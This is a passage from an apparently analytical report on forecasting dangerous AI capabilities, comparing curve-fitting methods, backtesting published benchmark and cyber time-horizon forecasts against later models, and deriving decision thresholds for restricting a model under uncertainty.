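The three average dates for one-month tasks are within ten months of each other. For 125-year tasks, the earliest and latest are 31 months apart, and the quadratic's average date is a year and a half before the start of the straight line's interval. An analyst who fitted only the straight line would have considered the quadratic's average date nearly impossible.

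The data ruled out some possibilities, but only within a chosen family of curves. The power-law fit excluded slower-than-exponential growth, yet a saturating curve, which eventually levels off, fit the same results about as well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. Moss did not fit a line with a break, although there is a visible kink among the older models.

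Moss points out that these intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact. The choice of curve matters far more than the uncertainty in those times. Including that uncertainty widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14% in a separate analysis by ErnestScribbler.

The choice of curve also affects the forecast more than a large disagreement about the current level does. At an 80% success rate, Moss's horizons are about ten times shorter for a task picked at random than for a task of typical difficulty for its length, because the hardest tasks pull the average down. Switching between these definitions moves the straight line's 125-year date by 20 months, while switching from the straight line to the quadratic moves it by 34 months for typical tasks and 44 months for random ones.

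A high R² doesn't show that a relationship is linear, even within the observed range. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line between the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI and the logarithm of the time humans take to do them, with an R² of 0.81. But Fithian and a co-author found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in much the same data, and allowing for it improved predictions of held-out results.

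### Testing whether a model is within range

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, studied this problem in political science and showed why it gets worse with distance. Take two curves, g₁ and g₂, that agree at some point in the middle of the data and whose slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At a distance d from that point, each curve can have changed by at most its steepest slope times d. Therefore

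|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × d

The maximum disagreement between two equally good models grows in proportion to the distance from the data. King and Zeng conclude that choosing a model more carefully can't help far from the data, because there are no observations there to judge it by. The analyst instead needs better data, better theory or a different question.

King and Zeng treat a case as an extrapolation if it lies outside the convex hull of the data. For one covariate, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value. For two, it is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around all the points on a plot. With more covariates the hull is hard to draw, but King and Zeng found a way to check whether a point is inside it without constructing it.

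A model can be within range on every covariate and still be outside the hull. Suppose the tested models used between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP and have indices between 105 and 158. A new model was trained with 10^23 FLOP and has an index of 150, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a larger one. Both numbers are well within range. But the outermost models in the record are these four:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
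|---|---|
| 10^22 | 105 |
| 10^23 | 130 |
| 10^26 | 140 |
| 10^26 | 158 |

At 10^23 FLOP, the polygon joining the tested models covers only indices from about 114 to 130, so the new model is 20 points above that range. The regression will still produce an estimate by adding the effects of low compute and high ability, but no tested model has this combination, so we can't check whether the effects add.

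If release date is one of the covariates, every new model fails the test, because its date is later than any in the record. A measure of distance is then more useful than a yes-or-no answer. King and Zeng take the difference between two cases on each covariate, divide it by that covariate's range, and average the results. Using compute and index alone, a new frontier model with 10^26.3 FLOP and an index of 165 is 0.10 from the nearest of the four outermost models. The small model with an index of 150 is 0.19 from the nearest of them, so its estimate is less trustworthy, even though its score is within the observed range.

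They also calculate what share of the data is reasonably close to the case in question. In their data on countries, about a quarter of the observations were within a distance of 0.1 from the case of Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989, and almost none were that close to the case of Saudi Arabia becoming one in 1996.

Critics called the hull test too strict because most cases fail it when there are many covariates and few observations. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), King and Zeng replied that such data really are sparse. Ten covariates with ten bands each make ten billion combinations, so filling every one takes at least that many observations. The danger regression has only three main covariates, but with ten bands each they still make 1,000 combinations, and 60 tested models can fill at most 6% of them.

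### Abilities that appear suddenly

King and Zeng's inequality requires a limit on how steep slopes can be, which rules out sudden jumps. But the "emergent" abilities of language models do seem to jump. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main objection, raised by Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. When researchers measured the probability a model gave to each correct piece of the answer, performance improved smoothly.

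Simple arithmetic can produce such a jump. If a task has 30 steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p³⁰. As p rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the completion rate rises from 0.1% to 4%, 21% and 74%. The jump still affects how dangerous the model is, since an attack that fails at the last step may achieve nothing. But an evaluator can anticipate it by recording success on individual steps, which improves even while the completion rate for whole attacks is still near zero.

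A smoother measure is not always a better guide to the outcome. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven weak models by how much probability they gave to the reference solutions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance, this ranking scored 0.33 on a mathematics competition and −0.05 on a broad set of very hard questions.

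Their own method keeps the original score and makes the test easier. They show the model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence each word it writes, and they vary the amount of help H. Even models that score near zero without help then improve smoothly, and more help has much the same effect as more compute. They fit one curve to all the results,

accuracy ≈ σ(β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃)

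with adjustable upper and lower limits, and then set H to zero to predict the score of a larger model C without help. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. On several benchmarks and model families, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

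Hints supply new data, so they avoid King and Zeng's objection to just searching for a better curve. A cyber evaluator could replay the first part of a successful attack and let the model finish it. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest something similar for agent tests but have not tried it on safety evaluations. The method needs verified solutions and works within one model family. Its average error on the main series of models was 3.3 points with repeated training runs and 10.2 points with a single run at each size.

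Other evidence shows that some jumps don't come from the scoring. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten copies of each size that differed only in their random starting values. They tracked the probability of the correct next word, a smooth measure, and it still rose sharply within a short stretch of training. The timing varied between copies, and some small models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier and more reliably.

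The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of up to 16 components into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. If dangerous capabilities behave like this, one of two models with identical covariates could by chance have the ability while the other lacks it, a difference that normally distributed model effects describe badly.

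A random jump may still come with some warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small language models that differed only in their random starting values. The models learned induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time, after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every run, an internal component that attends to the previous word formed first, typically 975 steps before induction, or about 15% of the training time. The order in which the runs formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

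Howe calibrated intervals 300 steps wide on half of the runs, and they covered all 15 of the others. Howe then applied the same rule, without changing it, to new models in two different set-ups, where the intervals covered 10 of 10 runs in one and 9 of 10 in the other. To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. In a language where attending to the previous word was useful even without induction, the early sign appeared in all ten of these runs. Combining this sign with a behavioural measure removed the false alarms.

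So Howe could forecast, with reliable intervals, when one ability with a known early sign would appear in small models. Howe says the study does not establish that this works for frontier models. Nobody knows the early signs of most dangerous capabilities, and a frontier developer has a single training run, with no blocked copies for measuring false alarms. A new training recipe can also disrupt the calibration. Even if the method worked at that scale, a developer could use it to forecast an ability only after the training run had begun.

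### Remedies and their limits

An analyst who can't choose between the three danger curves can average them. With weights of 25% for the flattening curve, 50% for the straight line and 25% for the steeper curve, the estimated success rate at an index of 165 is 40%, close to the straight line's 38%. The chance that the true rate is above 50% rises from 30% under the straight line to 37%. But the analyst has to choose the weights by judgement, because the curves fit equally well. Weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, in the same order, give an estimated rate of 28%, while weights of 10%, 40% and 50% give 53%.

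Moss's example of averaging depends on the same kind of choice. It gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law, which puts 80% success on random 125-year tasks at about April 2031. Adding the straight line with equal weight would move the average to about May 2032. Averaging worked well for van Adrichem and colleagues when forecasts from two kinds of hint missed in opposite directions, but it can't correct an error that all the candidates share.

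Heavy-tailed model effects allow for a single model far above the line, as Claude Mythos Preview was on cyber tasks. With normal effects and a τ of 0.8, about one model in 11,000 would be 3 logits above its prediction, enough to raise 12% to 73%. With a Student-t distribution of the same scale and four degrees of freedom, the figure would be one in 100. Heavy tails also make the regression less likely to discount a surprisingly high test result. However, 30 models are too few to estimate how heavy the tails should be, and heavy tails don't correct the predictions if the trend has changed for every new model.

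A prior on breaks deals with that case by giving the trend some chance of changing direction. The growth of the index seems to have sped up twice in about five years, if METR's estimate for Anthropic holds for the whole frontier. If such changes happen at a constant rate, there is a 33% chance of another in the next year. Allowing for that chance would raise the forecast for next year's leader from 38% to 49%, if the change doubled growth from the start of the year. But two events are too few to estimate a rate well, and the 95% interval for that 33% runs from about 5% to 76%. There is no record of past breaks in the danger curve itself from which to estimate their rate.

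An analyst can avoid choosing a curve by calculating bounds instead. If the analyst assumes only that the slope beyond 150 stays between 0 and 0.2, the success rate at 165 is between 12% and 73%, before allowing for the model's individual effect. At 180 the range is 12% to 98%. The lower bound may be the more useful of the two, because it requires only that danger doesn't fall as ability rises. Even that assumption has exceptions, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, or gets worse and then recovers. The upper bound would fail if the success rate jumped suddenly.

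The best check on any of these methods is to fit it only to data from before some past date and predict what came next, as Epoch AI did when it compared trends. This tests the whole procedure, including its intervals, on models left out of the fit. To test the full forecast fairly, the analyst must also predict the index, using only what was known at that date.

Ten such predictions, however, provide little evidence about whether the intervals are reliable. If intervals that should cover 90% of new models cover only 70%, there is a 15% chance that they will cover at least nine out of ten. Most past releases also raised the index only slightly, and accurate predictions 3 points ahead are weak evidence that predictions 15 points ahead will be accurate. To test predictions that far ahead, the analyst would have to fit the curve only to models below 135 and predict those at 150, which leaves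 about 20 of the 30 models for fitting and very few to predict.

A method can also pass because the tests never changed the thing that would break it. Howe's original rule predicted an event by adding a fixed number of steps to the time of an early sign. It passed both blind tests, but the changes in those tests happened to leave the pace of learning almost unchanged. Halving the learning rate then stretched the gap between the sign and the event to 2.3 times its former length, far outside the rule's intervals.

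## How forecasts compared with the systems that followed

Pimpale and colleagues tested their method on past models in early 2025, then published forecasts for January 2026 and beyond. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts, along with several trends and predictions that other groups published later. All of them concern benchmark scores, capability indices or time horizons, so checking them tests only parts of the danger regression.

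### Six routes from compute or date to a score

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to predict how well the best models would do on a benchmark. Two of them went directly from training compute or release date, written x, to the score:

score = σ(a·x + b)

The other four predicted general ability along a straight line, then converted ability into a score:

ability = c·x + d

score = σ(e·ability + f)

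The forecasters measured ability by either the first principal component of models' benchmark scores or the Elo rating from users' votes on LMArena. They fitted the straight line only to models that were the best so far. They fitted the S-curve to every model, assuming that leading and ordinary models of equal ability get the same score.

The backtest covered 38 models and six general benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. When they predicted a benchmark, they left it out of the principal component.

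The first test covered the S-curve alone, using the later models' actual ability, compute or date. Errors are root mean squares, with scores on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Predictor of the score | Error, all models |
|---|---|
| Principal component | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

They then tested complete forecasts, counting only frontier models.

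| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst predictor in the first test, but the best forecast in the second test started from it. The first test included small and mid-sized models, whose ability is hard to predict from release date. Among frontier models, ability rises almost linearly with date, with an R² of at least 0.91. Forecasting through the principal component probably worked better than using date alone because the S-curve could then be fitted to all the models instead of the few that set records.

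The error of 0.082 comes from very little data. Each group contained few frontier models, and some test windows covered only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about how the method performs over longer periods.

### The forecasts for January 2026

The real forecasts went from release date to Elo rating to score, the second-best route, because almost every frontier model had an Elo rating. They drew on runs of 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The models ran in a simple agent limited to 50 messages and two million tokens per run. The "low-elicitation" forecasts use only these runs, while the "high-elicitation" forecasts add the best public scores, which often come from agents tuned to the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple agent and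 62% with the best public one.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | 54% | 55% |
| High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | 87% | 66% |
| Forecast date for 90%, high elicitation | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| 95% interval for that date | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 80.8% | |
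| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 93.9% | 100% of the 35 exercises attempted |

Developers' scores can test only the high-elicitation forecasts. To check the others, someone would have to run the same simple agent on models from 2026.

Opus 4.6 came out five weeks after the forecast date and scored 6 points below the forecast on SWE-bench Verified. Mythos Preview then passed 90% only a month later than predicted, but *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, gives reasons to doubt its score of 93.9%. OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, such as tests that reject correct solutions. If models can't fairly solve those problems, the highest fair score is about 84%. To score 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have passed more than 50 of the faulty problems, possibly because it had memorised solutions. Anthropic looked for memorisation and concluded that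 it was not the main reason for the improvement.

Pimpale and colleagues assumed in their S-curve that models could reach 100%. The actual ceiling is lower, which helps explain why the January forecast was too high. It also means that the accurate date for 90% may be partly luck.

Progress on Cybench was faster than forecast. The high-elicitation forecast, a straight line on the logit scale, implies a score of about 75% in early April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model solved each of 35 exercises on all ten attempts. Anthropic left out the other five because of limits in its test infrastructure. Even if the model had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5%. Models therefore probably reached 90% about eight months before the central forecast, at the very start of the three-year 95% interval.

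Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because almost all the data came from models that predated reasoning models. They also noted that few people had worked on eliciting good Cybench scores, so there was more room for improvement than the public results suggested.

### Cyber time horizons that outran two trends

AISI's cyber time horizons also rose faster than expected. AISI says its curve summarises past results and is not a prediction, but it is a natural starting point for a forecast. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the length of task that the best models at each date complete 80% of the time, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

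In November 2025 the estimated doubling time for horizons was 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. Horizons grow 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then had horizons well above what either rate predicted.

AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is good evidence that no single model determined the estimate. But the check could not be used to predict the next two models' results, because it only reuses existing ones.

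AISI can't say how far above the curves Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. A model with a true success rate of 80% on such tasks would have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons.

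### How far ahead was Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, which adds many internal benchmarks. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a line to the scores of eight of its earlier record-setting models, up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored 1.0 point above it.

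Anthropic also divided the slope after a break by the slope before it, placing the break at each of the three preceding models in turn. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The highest ratio came from placing the break at Opus 4.6, where the later slope covers only two months and one new model. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change that slope by 6 points a year, and the 95% interval for the score is almost 7 points wide. The 5.8-point gap is therefore more useful than the ratios.

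Other analysts got quite different results.

| Estimate | Mythos Preview ahead of trend | GPT-5.5 ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic models only | About 5 months | |
| Epoch AI's Cyber ECI | 7 months (90% interval 3 to 13) | 3 months (1 to 5) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, cyber tests | 0.75 months (90th percentile 2.6) | 1.4 months (90th percentile 4.8) |
| *How good is Mythos?*, reconstructed ECI | 1 to 2 months (−1 to 4.5) | |

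The two cyber estimates differ mainly because they were based on different benchmarks. In May, *How good is Mythos?* relied heavily on CyberGym, which Epoch AI considers essentially saturated. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. By June, Epoch AI could use two newer benchmarks that neither model had saturated, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and these showed a clear gap between the models.

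Mythos Preview also had two versions. The earlier one finished AISI's simulated corporate network attack in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished the harder simulation. The later one, which Anthropic gave to its partners, finished the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder simulation in 3 of 10. An analyst who records only the name "Mythos Preview" would mix the results of two rather different systems.

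Anthropic's estimate compares Mythos Preview only with the company's own earlier models. On the public index, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* lists a score of 156 for Anthropic's best model of February 2026 and 160 for an OpenAI model released on 5 March, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up. The dates also slightly favour Mythos Preview, because *How good is Mythos?* notes that it dated Mythos Preview by its announcement and other models by their general release, although some of those were available to selected companies weeks earlier.

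Straight-line extrapolation predicted general ability well, and the surprises were mostly in hacking. The reconstructed ECI of about 160 is in the middle of the 156 to 164 range that Epoch AI's trend predicted for a record-setting model in early April. METR's software horizons were also close to trend. AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

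The size of a model's lead over the trend matters for a danger estimate. Suppose a regression on date alone gives a model a 30% chance of being dangerous. If the model is seven months ahead of trend, the invented slope of about 2 logits a year puts its actual chance at 57%. Leads at the two ends of Epoch AI's interval would put it at 41% and 78%, and a lead of three weeks would put it at only 33%.

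### A larger model, a faster trend or a ceiling on the tests

If progress had sped up, Anthropic's later models should have risen further and further above the old line. If Mythos Preview was a single step up, later models of the same class should have stayed a constant distance above it. Anthropic's system cards show where the later models fell.

| Model | Score on Anthropic's index (95% interval) | Position relative to the old line |
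|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | 5.8 points above |
| Opus 4.7 | | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | | On the line |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | About as far above as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above |
| Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Above |

Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, close to the gain expected from the old slope of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued after an upward shift, and METR called the model roughly on trend. The best score rose by only about 3 points from April to early September, so there was no sign of further acceleration. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as above the historical line but on the trend seen since Mythos Preview. The exact gaps are uncertain because Anthropic refits the whole index for each report and the intervals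 are wide.

Treating the April jump as a new trend would have produced a badly wrong forecast. Even with the lowest ratio, 1.86, the slope would have been about 25 points a year, implying a gain of 10 points by early September. A one-time increase for the new class of model, like the era effect described earlier, would have worked much better than a steeper slope.

Model size could explain such a step. Opus 4.7 falls almost exactly on the line, which *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its extra size. Anthropic instead credits particular advances by human researchers, but keeps the details secret. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that AI had given them no significant help. Both explanations could be true if the research made a larger model worth training.

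Size alone does not easily explain Opus 5, which Anthropic calls the first Opus-class model above the trend. Whatever put the Mythos models above the trend may have spread to the Opus line by then. Published compute figures would help settle the question. If Mythos Preview was above the trend for its date but not for its compute, a regression that included compute would have predicted it better.

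A ceiling on test scores makes the best models look closer to the rest, so it can't explain the jump, but it does make the size of the jump uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are too easy for Mythos Preview, which widens the interval for its score. In cyber, the ceiling on older tests explains much of the disagreement between analysts. Leaked or memorised test questions would make the jump look larger. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark with the clearest signs of this problem, put Mythos Preview ten months ahead of trend.

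### Predicting METR's horizons from an index

METR's tests take time, so analysts have tried to predict a new model's time horizon from its score on a capability index. This resembles the second step of a danger forecast.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* read the scores of past models off Anthropic's chart and fitted a line to the logarithm of their horizons. The R² was above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. The line gave these predictions:

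| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted a regression to a different set of index scores for 14 reasoning-era models, with an R² of 0.977. It predicted a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. Both regressions fitted past models almost perfectly, but their predictions differed by a factor of 2.5.

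METR's tests could not show which forecast was closer. The longest task in the suite at the time took people 30 hours, and measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Predicting Time Horizon* had warned that METR might not be able to measure a horizon as long as the paper predicted, and suggested checking the 80% figure instead.

Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports a measured 80% horizon of over three hours, so the prediction of 5.5 hours was up to 1.8 times the measured value. At the recent growth rate of the horizons METR measures, that is an error of nearly four months.

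Uncertainty about the index score could account for most of this error. If 5 points correspond to one doubling, as Epoch AI found for its own index, the interval for Mythos Preview's score gives predictions ranging from 3.8 to 9.5 hours. METR's choice of curve could also account for some of the error.

Predictions for Opus 4.6 show how much an index can depend on a few scores. In February 2026 a forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the ECI and used a regression on eight models to relate the resulting index to METR's time horizons. The forecaster's social media followers had guessed an average of 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The regression predicted a much longer horizon, largely because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

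Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark results. Adding them to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro, and the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 fell below that for GPT-5.3-Codex. The new fit predicted a horizon of 11 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro, well above both. METR later measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so the revision made the prediction for that model worse.

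Developers choose which scores to publish at launch, and the developers of these two models had each published only three or four usable results. With so few results, a change in one benchmark's estimated difficulty can change how the models rank. A danger estimate made in the first days after a release has the same weakness.

### GPT-6 and other later models

Epoch AI's trend for record-setting models continued to predict general ability well. The middle of its range for early April was 160. Growth of 14 to 15.5 points a year then implies about 166 in early September. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Fable is the name of the generally available versions of Anthropic's Mythos models.)

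Progress may have been faster since then. The best score on Epoch AI's index has reached 173, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names those two models as the highest scorers. The same line gives about 169 for mid-November, when both were new, so 173 is at the top of its range if the margin is still 4 points either way. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind the index in 2026, so scores published in different months may not be strictly comparable.

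The measured size of an advance depends on the index. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the company's general index, the same as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1. The ECI, however, showed a gain of 4 points for OpenAI. Lee's breakdown suggests that this gain was uneven. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The software score is probably the better predictor to use in a regression for hacking ability.

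Models' ability to develop exploits improved much more abruptly than their general ability. Anthropic tested four models on ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It awards up to 16 flags for progress on each flaw, with the last for a complete exploit that lets the attacker run any code.

| Model | Share of flags captured | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 |
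| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 |

The share of flags nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, while the number of complete exploits rose almost fifty-fold. A forecaster who counted only complete exploits would have had almost no data to fit before Opus 5. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so the gain probably came from general improvement. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same score on Anthropic's general index, but Mythos 5 produced a third more complete exploits.

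ExploitBench came out in May and helped distinguish Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 in June. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 100% on it. A forecast of ExploitBench scores made that summer would have been limited by the benchmark's maximum score within months.

A high index score is also weaker evidence of how well a model does long, varied work than of how well it does on benchmarks. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

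### How wide the intervals were, and which way they missed

Pimpale and colleagues calculated their intervals by refitting the forecast to 10,000 random resamples of the models. The 95% interval for when a model would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified was almost two years wide, and the interval for Cybench was three years wide. For matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide probably contains the true date, but it doesn't help a developer much with planning.

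The intervals were also lopsided. For a 90% score on Cybench, the interval ran from eight months before the predicted date to 28 months after it. The lopsidedness arises because the time to reach a level is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. If a level is 12 months away at the expected speed, progress at one and a half times that speed saves four months, while progress at half speed adds 12. Resampling past models produces faster and slower trends, but it can't produce a jump like the one Mythos Preview made in hacking.

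A better estimate of each model's ability would not have prevented this error. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change that gives the ECI better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets analysts compare models directly. This change helps with models that have already been tested, but not with forecasting a break in the trend.

Forecasts of hacking ability were mostly too low. AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7, and the next two leading models exceeded even the faster trend. Forecasts tended to be too high when the benchmark had a hidden ceiling on scores, as SWE-bench Verified did, or when the forecaster converted an index into an 80% time horizon. The straight-line forecast of general ability was the most accurate. A forecast of hacking ability would have had to allow for progress arriving at least eight months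 early to cover the Cybench result comfortably.

It is hard to say how often an error of that size will recur, because the evidence comes from a single model. Mythos Preview produced the early Cybench result and the largest leads on AISI's horizons, the Cyber ECI and Anthropic's index, so these results are closer to one independent observation than to four.

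## Acting on an uncertain estimate

A developer has to decide what to do about a new model even when the estimate of its danger could be far off. Suppose the choice is whether to restrict the model to vetted users. Leaving a dangerous model unrestricted is a missed danger, and restricting a harmless one is a false alarm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then

expected cost of doing nothing = p × cost of a missed danger

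expected cost of the precaution = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Write R for the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. The precaution is cheaper when pR is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

p > 1/(1 + R)

If a missed danger is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds assume that the precaution prevents all the harm. If restricting access prevents only half of it, R roughly halves, and the 10% threshold rises to about 18%.

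Nobody can measure R precisely, because it compares the harm from an attack with things like lost revenue and lost defensive uses. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a missed danger is worse than a false alarm in uplift studies, which implies that R is above 1 but not how far above.

If R is very large, no realistic record of danger evaluations could justify doing nothing. Suppose evaluators had tested 60 models just like the new one and found none dangerous. With a uniform prior, the estimated probability that the new model is dangerous would still be 1 in 62, or 1.6%, so the precaution would be justified for any R above 61.

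### How uncertainty raises a low estimate

Four hypothetical models have estimated logits centred on −3, which corresponds to a probability of 4.7%. One closely resembles models that evaluators have tested, and its logit has a standard deviation of 0.5. Another is far outside the tested range, where the fitted curve may bend, and its standard deviation is 2. The other two fall in between. The table shows the mean probability of danger for each model, with R at 9.

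| Standard deviation of the logit | 95% range for the probability | Mean probability | Take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% to 12% | 5% | No |
| 1.0 | 0.7% to 26% | 7% | No |
| 1.5 | 0.3% to 49% | 9.7% | No, narrowly |
| 2.0 | 0.1% to 72% | 13% | Yes |

The mean rises because the logistic curve is bent. Raising the logit from −3 to −1 increases the probability from 4.7% to 27%, while lowering it to −5 reduces the probability only to 0.7%. To find the mean, an analyst draws many plausible logits, converts each to a probability and averages the results. Converting only the central logit would give 4.7% in every row.

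The rule depends only on the mean, because the expected losses are proportional to it. The developer should therefore restrict the last model but not the first. The two models have the same central estimate, and the decisions differ only because of extrapolation.

Above 50%, uncertainty lowers the mean probability. A model with a central logit of +3 has a probability of 95%, but with a standard deviation of 2 the mean is 87%. When R is above 1, this can't reverse a decision to take a precaution, because the threshold is below 50% and symmetric uncertainty never moves the mean across 50%. It can reverse the decision when a false alarm is the more harmful error. Suppose that wrongly withdrawing a widely used defensive tool would do nine times as much harm as leaving a dangerous one available. The threshold is then 90%, so lowering the mean from 95% to 87% changes the decision from withdrawing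 the tool to leaving it available.

### Can ignorance justify any precaution?

One objection is that this reasoning lets someone justify any precaution with R above 1 by claiming to be uncertain enough. As the distribution of the logit gets wider, the mean probability approaches 50% wherever the distribution is centred. Even a central estimate of 0.25% reaches the 10% threshold if the standard deviation of the logit is about 4.3.

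One reply is that the width of the estimate can also be wrong, and can be checked against past forecasts. A standard deviation of 4.3 logits means that the odds of danger could easily be 70 times higher or lower than the central estimate. If past forecasts made at a similar distance from the data were typically wrong by about one logit, 4.3 is far too wide. This check works well near the data, but few past forecasts were made far from it.

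One can also ask the analyst what would have to happen for the high values to be true. In the last row of the table, about a third of the 13% comes from the 7% chance that the model's real probability of danger is above 50%. If the developer had started training on exploit development, that would be a good reason to take this possibility seriously. If the analyst had solid grounds to rule it out, the mean would drop to 9% and the precaution would no longer be justified.

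The objection still partly applies to frontier models. Estimating the danger of any frontier model requires extrapolation, if only because its release date is later than those in the data, so a rule with a wide prior could recommend restricting every one of them. A developer that expects many false alarms should account for their combined harm when setting R. It should also set R before seeing the estimate, so that it can't choose a value to get the answer it wants.

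A further reply is that the developer has a third option, which is to test the model.

### Choosing which models to test

Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a missed danger 9. Suppose a test costs 0.1 units, detects 70% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm. The expected costs are then

do nothing: 9p

restrict now: 1 − p

test, and restrict only if the test is positive: 0.1 + 0.3 × 9p

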